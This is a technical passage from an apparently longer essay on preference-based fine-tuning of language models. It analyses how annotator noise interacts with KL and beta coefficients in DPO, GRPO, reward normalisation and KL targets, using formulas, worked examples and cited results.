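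When one T applies to every comparison, noise moves the policy along the best trade-off between utility and KL divergence. When T varies, the policy gains less utility than it could for the same average divergence. In the bell-curve formulas with s = 1, lambda = 1 and the same two temperatures, the utility gains are 2 and 0.5, an average of 1.25, for an average divergence of 1.06 nats. A policy with the same effective coefficient on both prompts would gain 1.46 for the same divergence, so unequal noise loses about 14% of the possible gain. If the temperatures differed only by a factor of two, the loss would be about 5%.

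### Caution or neglect

Keeping the policy closer to the reference model on the drug question might be a good thing, since the evidence there is weaker. With 100 labels per pair, a developer who knew both temperatures could estimate the utility gap with a standard error of 0.15 for the bug fix and 0.41 for the drug question.

But noisy labels and scarce evidence are different problems. Caution based on weak evidence should fade as evidence accumulates. With 10,000 labels per pair, the standard error for the drug question falls to 0.04, yet its effective coefficient is still four times as large.

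Caution is also easier to defend when annotators differ in taste than when they make mistakes. On questions of fact, it seems closer to neglect. If annotators split 62 to 38 because most of them can't tell which answer is medically correct, the policy gives the worse answer 27% of the time, and that mistake could hurt someone.

### What the comparisons can identify

If two groups of annotators judge the same pairs by the same utilities, we can identify the ratio of their temperatures. Suppose the careful group picks A over B 88% of the time and the hurried group 73%. The log-odds are about 2 and 1, and the utility gap is the same for both groups, so the hurried group's temperature is twice as high. We can check this ratio on a second pair. If the careful group picks the better response 95% of the time there, the hurried group should pick it about 82% of the time. A different figure would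 mean that the groups don't share utilities, or that their relative noise varies from pair to pair. These comparisons don't determine the absolute level of either temperature.

Noise is harder to compare across prompts than across annotators, because nobody compares a response to one prompt with a response to another. A developer could double the utilities and the temperature for the drug question alone, not the bug fix, and every predicted choice would stay the same. So even the ratio of the two prompts' temperatures is not identifiable. A 62% majority on the drug question could mean a large utility gap that annotators judge unreliably or a small one that they judge reliably. Dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation doesn't distinguish the two.

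*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examines a model with a separate scale for each prompt and reaches the same conclusion. It also proves that a single comparison between two different responses cannot determine a prompt's scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets the noise vary between responses to the same prompt, and proves that comparisons still don't determine the scale.

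Some earlier work avoided the problem by assuming the noise levels were known. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) gives each annotator a different known level, and *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives each annotator a separate level for each category of question. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) adds a procedure for estimating the levels. Any such procedure that uses only comparisons can estimate the levels only relative to one another.

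### Estimating noise from annotators' traits

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, learn the reward and the annotators' noise together. They use the scale-heterogeneity model from research on consumer choice, in which everyone shares the same utilities but some people choose more consistently than others. The probability of picking A is

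sigmoid((u(A) − u(B)) / T), with 1/T = b + g₁t₁ + g₂t₂ + …

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are traits of the annotator, such as age or education, and the model learns their weights g. The baseline term b is another known function of the traits, with its weight fixed at 1. The formula for 1/T doesn't include the prompt, so the model can't correct for questions that are hard for everyone.

The fixed weight sets the unit, which makes the answer unique. Shen and colleagues' rule that weights must sum to 1 is a similar convention. In the model, 1/T can be negative for annotators who tend to pick the worse response.

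The reward is a weighted sum of features from a frozen language model. The loss is convex in either the reward weights or the noise weights when the other set is held fixed, but not in both together, so the algorithm updates them in turn. Liu and colleagues prove that it converges if it starts close enough to the true values, with a squared error inversely proportional to the number of comparisons. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, their 95% confidence intervals for the weights contained the true values 94.8% to 95.8% of the time.

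They then fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Annotators aged 55 to 64 had a coefficient of 0.283 and those aged 35 to 44 had 0.188, so both groups chose more consistently than the baseline group. The coefficient was 0.203 for people somewhat familiar with language models and −0.079 for people unsure whether they had used one directly. Fluency in English added only 0.009. Changing which trait serves as the baseline term changes the sizes of the coefficients but not the ratios between them.

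The analysis assumes that annotators' traits are independent of the prompts and responses they judge. If older annotators judged pairs with clearer differences, and the reward features did not capture this, the model would underestimate their noise.

The fitted reward also helped to choose among up to 128 candidate answers per prompt. Picking the answer with the highest lower confidence bound, instead of the highest estimated reward, improved scores on a separate reward model by 0.7% to 2.2%. Both methods used the same fitted reward, so this result supports the confidence intervals rather than the noise correction.

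*Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) groups preferences by the values behind them and learns a temperature for each group instead of each annotator. When a preference belongs to several groups, the model averages their temperatures. On Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, it predicted 64% of choices correctly, compared with 61% for a model trained on majority labels. Its probabilities were also better calibrated within groups. Across groups, the slope of observed frequencies against predicted ones averaged 1.00, the ideal value, with a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with 1.13 and 0.15 for the majority-label model.

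Good calibration shows that the ratio of a score gap to a temperature is right, but not that either number is right on its own. In this model the scores also depend on the value group, so halving both a group's score gaps and its temperature leaves the predictions unchanged. Training a policy on the scores before they are divided by temperature would therefore rely on a scale that the comparisons don't determine.

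### Why small gaps favour a small beta

In DPO, the optimal policy margin Delta for a pair is the utility gap divided by the product of beta and T. To give every pair the same effective coefficient, a developer would have to set beta in inverse proportion to T. Since T is unknown, several methods adjust beta using a measurable quantity instead.

Much of this work starts from an experiment in *β-DPO* by Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024). They trained Pythia models on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, which they call low-gap data because the two responses are often similar. For high-gap data, they kept each preferred response and replaced the other with one written by a small Pythia model. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the preferred responses in the test data. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from about 42% to 33% after training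 on low-gap data, and raised it from 7% to 31% after training on high-gap data.

Wu and colleagues suggest that pairs of similar responses are informative enough to justify large updates, and that a small beta makes the model overfit to pairs whose responses clearly differ. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the result by how the gradient is distributed across pairs. For a pair with gap z, the gradient has size beta · sigmoid(−beta · z).

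| Gap z | Gradient at beta = 5 | Gradient at beta = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (model ranks the pair wrongly) | 4.6 | 9.9 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 (model ranks the pair correctly) | 0.38 | 0.07 |

A larger beta therefore concentrates training on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly and gives almost no weight to pairs it already separates well. This helps with high-gap data because it has many pairs at both extremes. In low-gap data, most pairs lie near the middle, and a smaller beta lets them contribute more evenly.

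This explanation doesn't involve annotator noise, and it fits SimPO better than DPO. SimPO, a DPO variant, drops the reference policy and scores a response by its average log-probability per token, so its gaps differ from the start. In DPO every margin starts at zero, so the gradients can differ in this way only after training has spread the margins out.

The experiment also provides little evidence about noise, because no annotator compared the artificial pairs and the preferred response wins every one by construction. With such one-sided labels, a small beta lets the margin grow much further before the gradient fades, which alone might explain the 7% win rate.

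### Two rules that make opposite choices

The beta-DPO method of Wu and colleagues sets one beta for each training batch. For every pair it calculates M = beta₀ · Delta, where beta₀ is the usual coefficient, typically 0.1, and then uses

beta = beta₀ · [1 + a · (average M in the batch − M₀)].

M₀ is a running average of M over earlier batches, and a is a constant between 0 and 1. The method also drops a fifth of each batch, mostly pairs with unusual values of M. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate on Anthropic's dialogues rose from 51.5% to 57.1%. Changing beta alone raised it to 55.2%, and dropping pairs alone raised it to 53.4%.

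M starts at zero for every pair, so it partly measures training progress. At the optimum of ordinary DPO, it equals the utility gap divided by T. A low value can therefore mean a small gap, noisy judging or a pair the model hasn't learned yet. The rule moves beta in the direction that evens out the effective coefficients if the low value comes from noise, but it exaggerates small differences relative to large ones if the low value comes from a small gap.

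Averaging over a batch removes most of the variation between pairs. If M has a standard deviation of 1 across pairs, a is 0.5 and each batch has 64 randomly chosen pairs, beta typically varies by only about 6%. Applying the rule to each pair separately worked much worse, even though it would track the signal more closely. On a mixture with 40% high-gap data, the win rate was 29.2% with ordinary DPO, 34.9% with the batch rule and 16.8% with the per-pair rule. Rho also points out that the formula can make beta negative. With a = 0.5, this happens when the batch average is more than 2 below M₀, and training would then favour the rejected responses.

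The epsilon-DPO method of Lee and colleagues sets beta separately for each pair. It estimates how the policy's preference for the chosen response would change under a slightly different beta. If a smaller beta would strengthen that preference, the method uses beta/(1 + ε) for the pair, and if a larger beta would, it uses beta/(1 − ε). The average of the pairs' betas over the batch becomes the starting beta for the next step.

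Retraining at each beta would be too slow, so the method estimates the other policies by mixing the current policy's token scores with the reference policy's, as in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. By the exact formula for whole responses, dividing beta by k makes the log-probability difference between the two responses equal to the reference's difference plus k · Delta. This sum increases with k whenever Delta is positive, so the test checks whether the policy has moved towards the picked response since training began. The check is only approximate because the method mixes scores token by token. It mainly measures training progress, and a mislabelled pair can look the same as one the model hasn't learned.

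Lee and colleagues found that their rule gives a larger beta to pairs with smaller margins, which is the opposite of what beta-DPO does. They argue that the larger beta strengthens the gradient on confusing examples, and that a large margin doesn't always mean a large difference in quality.

The rule also changes beta over time. If 70% of pairs get a smaller beta and 30% get a larger one, with ε = 0.01, the starting beta falls to about a fifth of its original value in 400 steps. Some of the improvement may therefore come from gradually weakening the penalty for all pairs. In the paper's experiments, a larger ε did make both KL divergence and performance rise faster.

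### Removing beta from the loss

Fan and colleagues take beta out of the loss altogether. Let a_w and a_l be the average log-probabilities per token of the picked and rejected responses. The xi-DPO method trains on the ratio

m = (a_w − a_l) / |a_w + a_l|.

Multiplying both log-probabilities by beta doesn't change m, which always lies between −1 and 1. If the averages are −0.5 and −1, m is 0.33. The loss is roughly the squared distance between m and a target ξ, and it has almost no effect once m exceeds the target. Developers compute m before training and set ξ at the 95th percentile of its values for low-gap data and the 99.9th for high-gap data. This gave targets of 0.35 and 0.28 on two low-gap datasets, and 0.9 and 0.45 on two high-gap datasets.

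These percentiles describe how the starting model scores the responses, but they don't measure noise, the utility gap or training progress. Noise still affects the result when similar pairs have conflicting labels. If a share P of annotators picks A, the average loss is lowest at m = (2P − 1) · ξ. For a utility gap of 2, doubling T from 1 to 2 lowers P from 88% to 73%, which lowers m from 0.76ξ to 0.46ξ.

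Wu et al., Lee et al. and Fan et al. all tested their methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with set-ups modelled on SimPO's. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Where beta is smaller | Win rate | DPO in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| beta-DPO | batches with small margins | 43.4% | 40.4% |
| epsilon-DPO | pairs with larger margins, on average | 46.4% | 40.3% |
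| xi-DPO | no beta | 47.1% | 40.2% |

Two rules that adjust beta in opposite directions both beat DPO, and so does a method without beta, so it's hard to attribute the gains to a better match between beta and the annotators' noise.

### Using a separate reward model

The margin-adaptive method of Rho keeps beta fixed and changes the weight of each pair in the loss. It first trains a reward model on the same comparisons. If h is the reward gap in favour of the picked response, the weight is

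sigmoid(c · h) / sigmoid(h),

where c is above 1 when h is close to zero and below 1 when h is far from it. Take a pair with a 73% majority, so that the gap is 1, and let c be 3. Labels that agree with the majority then count 1.3 times and the others 0.18 times, which turns the 73% majority into a 95% one. The policy learns beta · Delta = 3 instead of 1, the same optimum as with beta cut to a third.

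The method is meant to shrink the target for clear pairs, but above a chosen threshold it reduces only the weight of labels that agree with the reward model. The target that minimises the average loss is then at most 0.69 below the original gap, however small c is. With few labels per pair, the lower weight can still make the margin grow more slowly.

Rho tested the method by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 comparisons of summaries, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The method's win rate minus its loss rate was 31 to 35 percentage points against DPO and 2 to 11 against beta-DPO, depending on the sampling temperature. Most of the gain came from strengthening close pairs. A version that did only this scored 80 to 83 points against the untrained model, compared with 48 to 52 for a version that only weakened clear pairs and 42 to 45 for DPO. Rho notes that the tests cover one model family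 and one task.

Unlike the margins in beta-DPO and epsilon-DPO, h doesn't depend on how far the policy has trained, though it does depend on how long the reward model trained. Ideally, h equals the utility gap divided by T. If h is small for the drug question because annotators can't see a real difference, multiplying it by 3 restores part of what the noise removed. But if h is small because the two answers are almost equally good, multiplying it by 3 trains the policy to strongly prefer one for little benefit.

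## Does normalising the reward or fixing the KL remove the dependence on noise?

Adjusting beta pair by pair would require an estimate of the noise, which comparisons don't provide. Two older practices don't need this estimate. Developers can divide the rewards by their standard deviation, or fix the KL divergence and adjust the coefficient to reach it. Either practice can remove the effect of a noise temperature T that is the same for every comparison. The effect of noise that varies from prompt to prompt is harder to remove, and the one common method that removes it also discards real differences in quality.

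### Dividing by the standard deviation

Let s be the standard deviation of utility across the reference policy's responses. If the learned reward is u/T plus a constant, its standard deviation is s/T, and dividing one by the other gives

(u/T) / (s/T) = u/s.

T cancels exactly, so nobody has to estimate it. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref · exp(u / (lambda · s)), so the effective KL coefficient is lambda times s instead of lambda times T. Careful and hurried annotators with the same utilities would lead to the same policy.

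Once the reward is standardised, lambda is measured per standard deviation of utility, s, which depends on the prompts and the reference policy. In the bell-curve model, the KL divergence is then 1/(2 · lambda²) and the utility gain is s/lambda. At lambda = 0.2, the KL divergence is 12.5 nats whatever s is, but the utility gain is 5 units if s is 1 and 2.5 if the reference policy's responses vary half as much in quality.

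The cancellation fails if T differs between prompts. If T is 0.5 for the bug fix and 2 for the drug question, and s is 1 for both, the rewards have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, or 1.46 when pooled. Dividing the rewards by 1.46 changes their standard deviations to 1.37 and 0.34, which are still in the ratio 4 to 1.

Arbitrary constants in the reward also limit how much standardisation helps. Comparisons leave one constant per prompt undetermined, and a standard deviation pooled over prompts includes the spread of these constants. Suppose the constants have a standard deviation of 2, while rewards within each prompt have a standard deviation of 1. If T doubles and the constants stay the same, the weight on utility falls by 46% with standardisation, only slightly less than the 50% without it. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward before standardising solves this, but requires several responses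 per prompt.

Fitting error is the most troublesome of the three. If the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and are unrelated to utility, then with s = 1 they make up a fifth of the reward's variance at T = 1 and half of it at T = 2. Standardisation makes the policy move equally far in both cases, so much more of the movement is due to errors at T = 2. In the extreme case where annotators flip coins, a raw reward learned from plenty of data would be almost flat, and the KL penalty would keep the policy near the reference. Standardisation would scale the remaining errors up to a variance of 1 and train the policy on them. It therefore removes some protection that the small scale of a reward learned from noisy labels would otherwise provide.

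### Before or after the KL penalty

Let σ be the standard deviation. Dividing the reward before subtracting the penalty gives

r/σ − lambda · KL = (1/σ) · (r − lambda · σ · KL),

which has the same optimum as the raw reward with a coefficient of lambda · σ. When T doubles, σ halves, and the change cancels. Dividing afterwards gives (r − lambda · KL)/σ. This rescales the whole objective and leaves the optimum where it was, so T keeps its full effect. Only the size of the training steps changes, much as it does with the centred-softplus loss.

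OpenAI's 2019 code both normalised the reward and fixed the KL. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* scaled the reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's responses. The stated aim was to keep the reward's scale consistent across training, which mattered because the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during some runs. According to Hugging Face's reconstruction in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), the code then subtracted the KL penalty token by token, divided the combined signal by its standard deviation in each minibatch, and standardised the advantages, which are estimates of how much better each token turned out than expected. Of these three normalisations, only the initial scaling of the reward model affects the balance between reward and KL.

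*Llama 2* (2023) also normalised the reward before applying the KL penalty. Its developers whitened the reward scores, shifting and scaling them to a standard mean and variance, partly to "balance properly with the KL penalty term". They set the coefficient to 0.01 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. The bell-curve formula would put the optimum for 0.01 at 5,000 nats, so other limits on training must have determined how far these models moved. The scores came from two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. If one model's scores were more spread out than the other's, whitening the combined scores would not have removed that difference.

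In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) followed a later OpenAI recipe that only shifts the rewards, so that human-written summaries score zero on average. They trained reward models of three sizes on the same comparisons. The scores on held-out summaries had standard deviations of 1.66, 1.36 and 1.91, but the KL coefficient was 0.05 for all three. If scores on the reference policies' responses had the same standard deviations, the optimal policies' KL divergences would differ by up to a factor of two.

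They also tested whitening after the KL penalty. It made the summaries shorter and lowered their win rate, but the models performed similarly when the comparison controlled for length. The summaries may be shorter because the whitening function subtracts the mean m, divides by σ and adds m back, which adds m · (1 − 1/σ) to every token's scaled reward. Longer responses accumulate more of these shifts, so whitening can favour shorter or longer responses even though it preserves the ratio of reward to KL.

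In newer methods, the effect of normalisation depends on whether the KL penalty has already been subtracted from the reward. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts lambda times the KL term from the reward and then standardises the result over the whole batch, typically 1,024 samples or more, so doubling T still doubles the effective coefficient. Its variant for complex reasoning tasks subtracts the mean reward for each prompt, divides by the batch's standard deviation and adds the KL penalty as a separate loss. A uniform T then cancels, as do the constants for each prompt.

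### One standard deviation per prompt

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning models, samples a group of responses to one prompt and gives each an advantage of

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

GRPO normalises the reward but not the KL penalty, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) does the same. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that, for large groups, this amounts to dividing a prompt's expected reward by the standard deviation of its rewards under the previous step's policy. Relative to the raw reward, each prompt therefore has its own effective KL coefficient, equal to the coefficient set for training, lambda, times that standard deviation.

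GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes T even when T varies between prompts. The bug fix and the drug question had reward gaps of 2 and 0.5. When the policy gives each response half the time, the standard deviations are 1 and 0.25, so both gaps become 2. But the drug question's gap would also become 2 if it were small because the two answers were almost equally good. With groups of two, the advantages are always +1 and −1, whatever the size of the gap.

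The coefficient also changes during training, because the standard deviation is that of the current policy's rewards. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the standard deviation is √(p · (1 − p)), where p is the success rate. With lambda at 0.04, the KL coefficient relative to the raw reward is 0.02 for a prompt the model solves half the time and 0.004 for one it solves 1% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that the success rate at which repeated GRPO updates settle is higher than the reference policy's.

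Vojnovic and Yun also find that GRPO's penalty behaves like KL(π_ref ‖ π), with the two policies swapped, so the exponential formula for the optimal policy no longer applies. For a prompt with two possible responses and large groups, setting the gradient to zero gives

p − √(p · (1 − p)) / lambda = p_ref,

where p is now the trained policy's share of the better response and p_ref is the reference policy's share. The equation contains neither the reward gap nor T. Starting from 50%, the policy ends up giving the better response 85% of the time at lambda = 1 and 99.96% at lambda = 0.04. The second value was the default in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, when Vojnovic and Yun wrote, and they suggest that the reward may largely outweigh the reference policy at such settings.

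Hu and colleagues object that groups are small, often four or eight responses, and that a standard deviation near zero makes the advantages explode. They are right about small groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from four of them is typically off by about 40%, so the coefficient fluctuates from step to step. But the advantages cannot explode, because none can exceed √(G − 1) in a group of G responses, or 2.6 in a group of eight. Instead, the factor by which GRPO magnifies a trivial difference grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero. If all the scores are exactly equal, the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

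In their test on general chat, GRPO and REINFORCE++ scored 46.8 and 46.7 on a benchmark of hard user requests, but GRPO's KL divergence rose much faster. They attribute the faster rise to GRPO exploiting the reward model. However, the methods differ in both the standard deviation they use and how they apply the KL penalty, so the test can't isolate the cause.

| Method | What it divides | Standard deviation taken over | Does a uniform T cancel? |
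|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2019 code | reward, before the KL penalty | reference policy's responses to all prompts | yes |
| Llama 2 | reward, before the KL penalty | scores from both reward models together | yes |
| Huang and colleagues | nothing, or reward minus KL penalty | minibatch, if used | no |
| REINFORCE++ | reward minus KL penalty | batch | no |
| REINFORCE++ with baseline | reward minus prompt mean | batch | yes |
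| GRPO | reward minus prompt mean | responses to the same prompt | yes, even if T differs between prompts |

The "yes" entries assume that the reward model has learned u/T without error. Those in the first two rows also assume that the constants for each prompt don't change with T.

### Fixing the KL divergence

A developer can instead choose a KL budget B and look for the policy with the highest expected reward whose average divergence is at most B. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policy wins, so a uniform T has no effect. Lambda is still there, as the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, but the developer solves for it instead of setting it. In the bell-curve model the solution is

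lambda = s / (T · √(2B)).

With s = 1 and a budget of 10 nats, lambda is 0.22 at T = 1 and 0.11 at T = 2. The effective coefficient, lambda times T, is 0.22 in both cases.

In practice, a controller adjusts lambda during training. The version in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* is

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new lambda = lambda · (1 + 0.1 · e).

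Lambda rises when the policy has moved too far and falls when it hasn't moved far enough. It changes by at most 2% per update, so halving it takes about 35 updates. The researchers introduced the controller because runs with the same coefficient and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. They aimed for a divergence of 6 nats when training a model to write vivid descriptions and 10 nats for cheerful text.

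Reaching the target KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the policy gets the highest reward obtainable there. In a test with a known reward, the researchers estimated the best reward obtainable at each KL divergence. After two million training samples, their policies were still well short of it, although longer training closed most of the gap. Controllers can also fail. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) shows a single-seed run with a 125-million-parameter model in which the reward began to fall midway, because the policy had moved so far that the KL penalty outweighed the reward.

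Best-of-K sampling limits the KL divergence without a coefficient. The developer samples K responses and keeps the one with the highest score. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses the known bound on the divergence, log(K) − (K − 1)/K, which is 3.2 nats for K = 64. Rescaling the reward, or transforming it in any other way that preserves the order, has no effect because only the ranking matters.

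### How large a budget, and for which prompts

None of this determines how large the budget should be. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) discarded every run that ended above 20 nats, because in practice larger divergences tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward. That limit is a reasonable rule of thumb for that set-up, but it can't apply generally, because divergence adds up over tokens. Ten nats is 0.42 per token over the 24-token continuations of the 2019 experiments, but 0.02 per token over a 500-token answer.

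The KL budget should arguably depend on the noise. If the reward model has learned u/T exactly, noisier annotators are no reason to move the policy less. But with a limited number of comparisons, noisier labels produce a less reliable reward, and a fixed budget, like standardisation, still moves the policy just as far.

A limit on the average divergence also lets the divergence vary between prompts. The solution uses the same lambda for every prompt, so in the bell-curve model each prompt's divergence is proportional to (s/T)². With an average of 10 nats, equal s and the two temperatures from before, the bug fix gets 18.8 nats and the drug question 1.2. This split loses 14% of the possible gain in utility, as it did with a fixed coefficient. Giving each prompt 10 nats would recover the loss here, but it would also give 10 nats to prompts where all the responses are about equally good. Dividing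 each prompt's reward by its own standard deviation and using the ordinary KL penalty has the same effect.

Many developers have stopped using KL targets. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes a return to small constant coefficients, or to no KL penalty at all in many recipes for reasoning models. TRL's developers deleted its adaptive controller, and the open-instruct library uses a constant coefficient of 0.05. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* and OpenDILab's LightRFT library still implement the 2019 method. For TMax, a 2026 recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert's team found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and set the coefficient to zero. Lambert says the trend arose because rewards from automatic checks are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models are, a reason that doesn't apply to rewards fitted to comparisons.

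### Changing the coefficient after training

Decoding-time realignment changes a trained model's coefficient from lambda to lambda/k without retraining. The exact policy for lambda/k mixes the log-probabilities that the reference and trained models give to whole responses. Normalising that mixture over all possible responses is impractical, so Liu and colleagues mix the two models one token at a time. Let h_ref and h* be the scores (logits) that the reference and trained models give to every possible next token. The next token then comes from the distribution

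softmax(k · h* + (1 − k) · h_ref),

where softmax turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The result is exact at k = 0 and k = 1. At other values it is an approximation, because the exact mixture would also take into account what responses could follow each token.

Liu and colleagues compared the approximation with models retrained at each coefficient. In one test, a small model earned a reward for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens, and the two approaches gave similar rewards and similar distributions of length. In another, they trained a model to summarise Reddit posts at lambda = 0.1 and tried values of k from 0.5 to 10, which correspond to coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.01. A larger language model judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The results for the mixed and retrained models generally agreed, even at large k, and both showed that 0.1 had been too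 high. Generating text with the mixture takes twice the time and memory. Averaging the two models' weights avoids this but works less well, so they suggest using the mixture to find promising coefficients and retraining only at those.

*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to image generators. Over 15 comparisons with retrained models, the average error in PickScore, a learned measure of how much people like an image, was 0.00036, about a quarter of the scores' standard deviation of 0.0014. These results cover k between 0 and 1. Image quality deteriorated when k went well above 1, so extrapolation seems riskier for images than for summaries.

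Decoding-time realignment doesn't remove the dependence on T, but a suitable k can offset a uniform change in T. Liu and colleagues note that k can also differ between prompts. Setting k to 4 for the drug question and 1 for the bug fix would give both the same effective coefficient, but the developer would need a way to learn that one temperature was four times the other.

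## Do tuned coefficients carry over to another dataset or reward model?

Tuning a KL coefficient takes many training runs, so developers often start from a value that worked elsewhere. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) note in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* that people generally reuse published settings across related models and experiments, assuming the settings will transfer. If two datasets differ only in annotator noise, a simple rule converts the old coefficient into the new one. Usually the datasets differ in many other ways too. Experiments so far show that reuse can fail badly, but they don't show that noise is the reason.

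### The rescaling rule

Annotator noise affects the optimal policy only through lambda times T. If the noise temperature changes from T₁ to T₂ and nothing else changes, the optimal policy stays the same when

lambda₂ = lambda₁ · T₁ / T₂.

Kruzhilov's formula gives the same rule for beta in DPO, so noisier labels need a smaller coefficient. If beta = 0.1 was right for annotators with T = 1, then 0.05 is right for T = 2 and 0.2 for T = 0.5.

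The rule uses only the ratio of the two temperatures. But estimating that ratio from comparisons requires both groups of annotators to judge the same pairs, and two datasets seldom have any pairs in common.

### The case for a larger coefficient

Practical advice tends to go the other way. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, recommends starting at beta = 0.1, using 0.2 for noisy data, and going down to 0.01 only if the data are extremely clean. (A box earlier in the same chapter has beta the other way round, with large values moving the policy aggressively.)

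A good statistical argument supports this advice. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) divides the performance gap between a trained policy and a better one into parts. One part is how much the reward model underrates the better policy's responses, and another is how much it overrates the trained policy's responses. The second part is hard to control because the same data determine both the reward model's errors and the policy, and training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. If noisy labels make these errors large compared with the real differences in quality, it seems sensible to keep the policy close to the reference.

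The rescaling rule leaves this out, since it assumes that the reward model has learned u/T exactly.

### When each effect wins

The bell-curve model can include both effects. Let utility have standard deviation s across the reference policy's responses, and let the learned reward be u/T plus an error with standard deviation q, unrelated to utility. Suppose also that each nat of divergence costs c units of utility, for damage that the reward doesn't measure, such as lost fluency. Training with coefficient lambda then gives

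utility gain = s² / (lambda · T)

KL = (s²/T² + q²) / (2 · lambda²).

The errors increase the KL divergence and add nothing to the gain. Maximising the gain minus c times the KL divergence gives

best lambda = (c / T) · (1 + q² · T² / s²).

The factor c/T is the rescaling rule. The factor in brackets is the total variance of the reward divided by the part of it that comes from utility. It grows with T because noise shrinks the real differences in reward while the errors stay about the same size. (For a close pair, n labels give a log-odds with a standard error of about 2/√n, whatever T is.)

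The best lambda is lowest at T = s/q, where errors make up half of the reward's variance. Noisier labels call for a smaller lambda below that temperature and a larger one above it. The table uses s = 1 and c = 0.2. Cutting q from 0.5 to 0.25 takes roughly four times as many labels.

| Noise temperature T | Rescaling rule alone | Best lambda, q = 0.5 | Best lambda, q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
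| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.025 | 0.43 | 0.13 |

Suppose a developer has found the best lambda for T = 1 and moves to a dataset with T = 2. With q = 0.25, halving lambda achieves 97% of the best possible net gain, and leaving it unchanged achieves 83%. With q = 0.5, halving it achieves only 64%, and leaving it unchanged achieves 96%. So the rule works when labels are plentiful, but when they are scarce it can do worse than ignoring the change in noise.

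In this model, setting lambda too low also does more harm than setting it too high. Doubling lambda from its best value loses a quarter of the net gain, while halving it loses the entire gain, so a developer who is unsure should choose the larger value. I think this asymmetry justifies the practical advice better than any claim that noisy data in themselves need a high beta.

Errors lower the largest net gain that any choice of lambda can achieve. With q = 0.5, this maximum is 80% of its error-free value at T = 1 and 50% at T = 2. Real errors probably grow as the policy moves away from the responses that annotators judged. The model omits this effect, which would favour a larger coefficient.

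### What happened when researchers added noise

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) controlled the noise directly in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained a large reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores as the true utilities. For each prompt, a smaller model with 770 million parameters wrote eight responses, which they grouped into four pairs. A simulated annotator then labelled the pairs by the Bradley-Terry rule at a chosen temperature.

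For 20% of the labels to disagree with the true scores, the temperature had to be 0.9 for summaries of Reddit posts and 0.53 for dialogue. For 40%, it had to be 3.9 and 2.45. At every noise rate from 5% to 45%, the temperature for summaries was 1.6 to 1.8 times as high as for dialogue, so a temperature copied from one task to the other would have produced a different noise rate.

They trained with DPO at beta = 0.5 and measured the win rate, which is how often the trained model's response scored higher than the starting model's. Below a noise rate of 30%, another 10 percentage points of noise reduced the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, training still helped a little.

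Raising beta generally failed to offset the noise, and on summaries it sometimes made the results worse. This is evidence against the usual advice, at least for a beta that was already high. It doesn't confirm the rescaling rule either, because testing the rule would require finding the best beta at each temperature.

In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in some of the pairs. At beta = 0.1, swapping 10% or 30% of the pairs made the KL divergence grow more slowly over one pass through the data, as one would expect if noise shrinks the reward gaps. With 40% swapped, lowering beta did not restore the performance of a model trained on clean labels.

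Random swaps affect preference labels differently from a higher temperature. If the original labels were consistent, swapping 40% of them leaves a log-odds of 0.41 on every pair, regardless of the difference in quality. A higher temperature T would shrink every log-odds by the same factor, so clear pairs would still have larger log-odds than close ones.

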